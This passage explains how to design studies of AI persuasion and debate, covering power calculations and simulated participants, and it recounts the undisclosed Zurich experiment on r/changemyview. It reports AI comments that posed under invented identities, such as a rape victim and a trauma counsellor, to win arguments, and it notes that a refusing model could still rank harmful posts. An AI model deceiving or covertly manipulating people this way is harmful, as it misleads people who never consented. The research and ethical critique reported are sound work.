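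A model can also answer the reasons each participant gives, as DebunkBot did with people who believed conspiracy theories. A second model can check far more of the first model's claims than professional fact-checkers could, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' largest trial.

Models don't blush or hesitate, which helps with the sixth criterion, but they may not argue equally hard for both sides. Khan and colleagues' debaters tended to concede when they had to defend a wrong answer, and models have political leanings. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), people were 10.6 percentage points more likely to end up on the model's side when the researchers told it to argue for a position than when it discussed the topic naturally. If a researcher gives a model firm instructions to argue for one side but lets it discuss the other naturally, any difference in persuasion will mostly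 reflect the instructions.

### A study that measures both persuasion and accuracy

To measure persuasiveness and accuracy together, a study needs at least four groups, or *arms*, with people assigned to them at random:

| Arm | What the participants read | What the researchers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Unrelated text of similar length | How many people answer correctly without help |
| Consultant who is right | Arguments for the correct answer | p_T, the chance of accepting a correct answer |
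| Consultant who is wrong | Arguments for the wrong answer | p_F, the chance of accepting a wrong answer |
| Debate | Arguments for both answers | Accuracy when someone can object |

The questions need known answers, and there should be many of them, because a result from one question may not hold for others. The consultants and debaters should be the same model, with the same instructions apart from the side they defend, the same number of drafts and the same permission to lie. Liu and colleagues' quiz met many of these conditions but had no debate arm.

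Length is harder to match. If every speaker writes 300 words, people in the debate arm read 600 and people in the consultancy arms read 300, so debate might do better just because it gives people more information. If the consultant writes 600 words, the amount of reading is equal, but the consultant can make twice as many claims as either debater. A careful study would include both versions, since the AI's lead over champion debaters disappeared when it had to write at human length and speed.

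Participants should state a probability for each answer before and after the exchange. Comparing the two shows who changed their mind and in which direction. A follow-up survey, perhaps a month later, shows whether they kept the new belief.

### How many people a study needs

Suppose people are right 50% of the time after a consultancy and 60% of the time after a debate. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference (80% *power*) while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. If each person answers one question, the usual approximation for the number of people in each arm is

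n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The part in square brackets measures how much the answers vary by chance. With the numbers filled in,

n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 384

A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so the study needs about 390 people per arm, or 1,560 for all four arms.

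Detecting a 20-point difference takes about 90 people per arm, but detecting a 5-point difference takes nearly 1,600. The smaller group in Carro and colleagues' comparison of debate and consultancy had about 80 people. With 80 people per arm, the true difference would have to be about 21 points for the same chance of detection.

A study needs even more people, about 750 in each of four groups, to test whether debate's advantage over consultancy grows from 10 percentage points with weak debaters to 20 with strong ones. The test compares two differences, each with its own chance variation. Studies with a follow-up survey also have to recruit extra people, because some don't come back. If 30% drop out, a study has to start with about 560 people per group to finish with 390.

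Asking each person several questions reduces the number of people a study needs, but one person's answers tend to resemble each other because some people know more or read more carefully. If the correlation between one person's answers is 0.1, ten answers give only about as much information as five from different people, and each arm needs about 75 people instead of the 39 it would need if the answers were independent. Adjusting for the beliefs people stated at the start also helps, roughly halving the number of people needed to detect a given shift in belief if their first and last ratings have a correlation of 0.7.

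### Simulated participants

Asking a language model how people would respond would be much cheaper. Researchers call this *silicon sampling*. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026), for example, a model receives a real participant's demographic details and personality scores. Acting as that person's "digital twin", it then goes through the same study, rating how much it believes statements that may be true or false.

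Early attempts to simulate participants with language models were promising. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023) compared 1,000 people with 1,000 simulated participants in a test of the *illusory truth effect*, the tendency to find a statement truer after seeing it before. Both groups showed the same pattern. The simulation also reproduced several results of an experiment in 15 countries, including the finding that anti-immigrant framing made news less persuasive, which had surprised the original researchers. But it missed others, such as the finding that the effect of populist messages depended on how deprived people felt.

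The largest test used 70 American experiments with almost 120,000 participants. As the economist Steve Bickley describes it, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues gave GPT-4 the experimental messages and descriptions of imaginary respondents, and compared its predictions with the real results. GPT-4 was often good at predicting which messages would have more effect, but its estimates of the effects were about twice their real size.

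Studies often find that simulated participants exaggerate people's responses. *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (2025) tested messages meant to encourage environmentally friendly behaviour. Simulated versions of real people moved in the same direction as the people themselves, but further, and wholly invented participants moved further still. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) used a task that involved rating the accuracy of political headlines. Simulations could show whether an effect existed and in which direction, but not reliably how large it was or how much it varied between groups.

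If a simulation exaggerates the effect of debate, a study planned around its forecast can be too small to detect the true effect. For example, a researcher might recruit 390 people per arm because a simulation predicts that debate will raise accuracy from 50% to 60%. If the true gain is only 5 percentage points, the study has about a 29% chance of detecting it.

Critics doubt that the models simulate people at all. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) reworded questions slightly in ways that greatly changed their meaning. The models' answers differed notably from people's, even for a model trained specifically on data from psychological experiments. Different models also gave very different answers to new questions. They conclude that researchers must check a model against real people for every new use. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues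 are more hopeful. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, they trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments, which improved the models' predictions for studies outside the training data.

Another problem in studies of accuracy is that the model may already have learned the answer that its imaginary person is supposed to be unsure about. Telling the model to hold a false belief doesn't solve this. When Carro and colleagues gave AI judges this instruction, the judges often responded to debate differently from people.

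Simulations are more useful alongside human participants than in place of them, because researchers can then measure the model's error and correct for it. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* examines this approach. For example, a model might predict that 1,000 arguments will move people by 18 points on average. If researchers test a random 100 of them on real people and find that the model's predictions for those are 8 points too high on average, the corrected estimate for the whole set is 10 points.

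### A better test is also a better persuader

Anyone who can predict which arguments will convince people can also choose the most convincing ones. *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) addresses both tasks. Its automatic scores for persuasiveness agreed fairly well with human studies, and the persuasive skill models learned from Twitter posts carried over to other social media and to logical argument.

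A model's refusals may not prevent this. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify the social media posts most likely to put people off COVID vaccines. Bickley points out that a model that refuses to write such posts might still help someone pick the most harmful ones from an existing set. He suggests that safeguards should cover ranking and targeting as well as writing.

Researchers who study persuasion usually reply that the danger exists whether or not they measure it, and that platforms and voters can't prepare for something nobody has measured. This is a good reason to publish how large the effects are and what reduces them, because a finding such as "a length limit removes the AI's lead" mainly helps the people who set the rules. Their argument is a weaker reason to release the trained persuader or the model that ranks its drafts.

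### The experiment on r/changemyview

Most persuasion trials use paid participants who know they are in a study, which makes the setting artificial. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich tried to avoid this by experimenting on people without their knowledge.

The researchers chose r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users. People post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. According to *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' own summary, their system randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of the AI. The "generic" version saw only the post. The "personalised" version also received the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from up to 100 of the author's earlier posts and comments. The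 third version was trained on comments that had won deltas. The system wrote 16 replies to each post, and an AI judge compared them in a knockout tournament to select the one to publish.

| Who wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18% |
| Generic AI | 17% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9% |
| Human users | 3% |

Personal data made little difference, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' much larger trial. The comparison with humans is less reliable, because the researchers did not randomly assign posts to receive human comments. Many users probably write a quick reply, while the AI submitted the best of 16 drafts. The AI's percentages also cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts, because the researchers excluded posts that later disappeared. The Decoder counts 137 deltas for 1,783 AI comments over the whole experiment, or about 8%.

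A delta also doesn't show that a comment was true. According to the forum's moderators, some of the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Readers couldn't check these stories, and an invented experience may have persuaded some of them. The researchers' summary does not compare comments that used false identities with those that didn't, so it can't show how much the lies added to the comments' persuasiveness.

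#### The dispute over consent

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it was over, and the moderators informed the forum in April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reproduces a statement in which the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify doing so. They said that telling people about the AI would have made the study impossible, and that a researcher had read every comment to make sure it was harmless.

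Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the project one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if its members suspected that they were talking to bots. The university at first defended the project. It issued the lead researcher a formal warning but called the risks minimal, and said that suppressing the results would be out of proportion to their importance.

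The university's ethics committee reviewed the plan in April 2024. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university says in Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* that the lead researcher left that September and began the experiment only afterwards. After the outcry and a threat of legal action from Reddit, the researchers apologised more fully and decided not to publish the results or use the data again.

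In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, sets out when researchers may study people without their consent. The study must pose no more risk than daily life, be the only way to answer its question, and produce knowledge worth having. Participants must learn about the study as soon as possible and be able to withdraw their data. If the research takes place inside a community, those who look after the community must also agree.

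The experiment clearly failed the last condition, because nobody asked the moderators, who say they gladly help researchers who approach them first. Hurst thinks it probably failed the "low risk" condition too, because the AI posed as a trauma therapist. The researchers' strongest argument is that they had no other method, since people who know they are in a study may behave differently. But Hackenburg and colleagues recruited people for conversations without telling them whether their partner was human, which keeps much of the secrecy and still lets people refuse to take part. With the moderators' support, researchers could do something similar on a forum by asking members to sign up in advance for a study in which some replies might come from AI.

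Even a study with full consent can leave people worse off, because some participants hear only arguments for a false answer. Correcting them immediately limits the harm, but the follow-up survey would then measure the effect of the correction as well as the persuasion. If researchers wait a month to run the survey first, participants may stay misinformed until then. Researchers can largely avoid the problem by delaying the correction only for questions on which a false belief is harmless, such as which of two cities is farther north.

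### Questions without an answer key

AI persuasion is easy to study on harmless questions with known answers, but people most want to know how it works on contested ones, such as immigration or the ethics of war. Irving and Askell noted this difficulty in 2019, arguing that if developers had another source of truth for such questions, they would train models on it and wouldn't need debate.

Irving and Askell first reply that researchers can start with questions whose answers they know but the judge doesn't, then move gradually to harder subjects. They compare good judges to "superforecasters", amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals for years. Researchers might find "superjudges" and trust them with questions that have no known answer. This works only if skill at judging carries over from one subject to another, which Irving and Askell list as an open question.

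They also suggest comparing formats, because a finding that judges are right 90% of the time in one format may not hold for a different subject or a stronger debater. A finding that one format is more accurate than another is more likely to hold, though the results with and without hidden text show that even this can depend on the task.

Answers to some contested questions can be partly checked. In one experiment, researchers sent employers about 5,000 job applications, and otherwise identical applicants got different numbers of replies depending on whether their names sounded white or African American. Nobody knows which applicants the employers should have hired, but most people agree that the name shouldn't matter. If hearing a debate about each application led judges to pay less attention to the name, their judgments would be more accurate in that respect.

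For other questions, the best result may be learning that people can't judge them and that AI systems shouldn't pretend to settle them. Irving and Askell worry most about experiments that wrongly show a method to be safe, for instance because the human liars were out of practice. They trust a failure more, because they expect the problem to get harder as AI systems improve. If ordinary people can already fool the judges, a more capable AI system probably can too.
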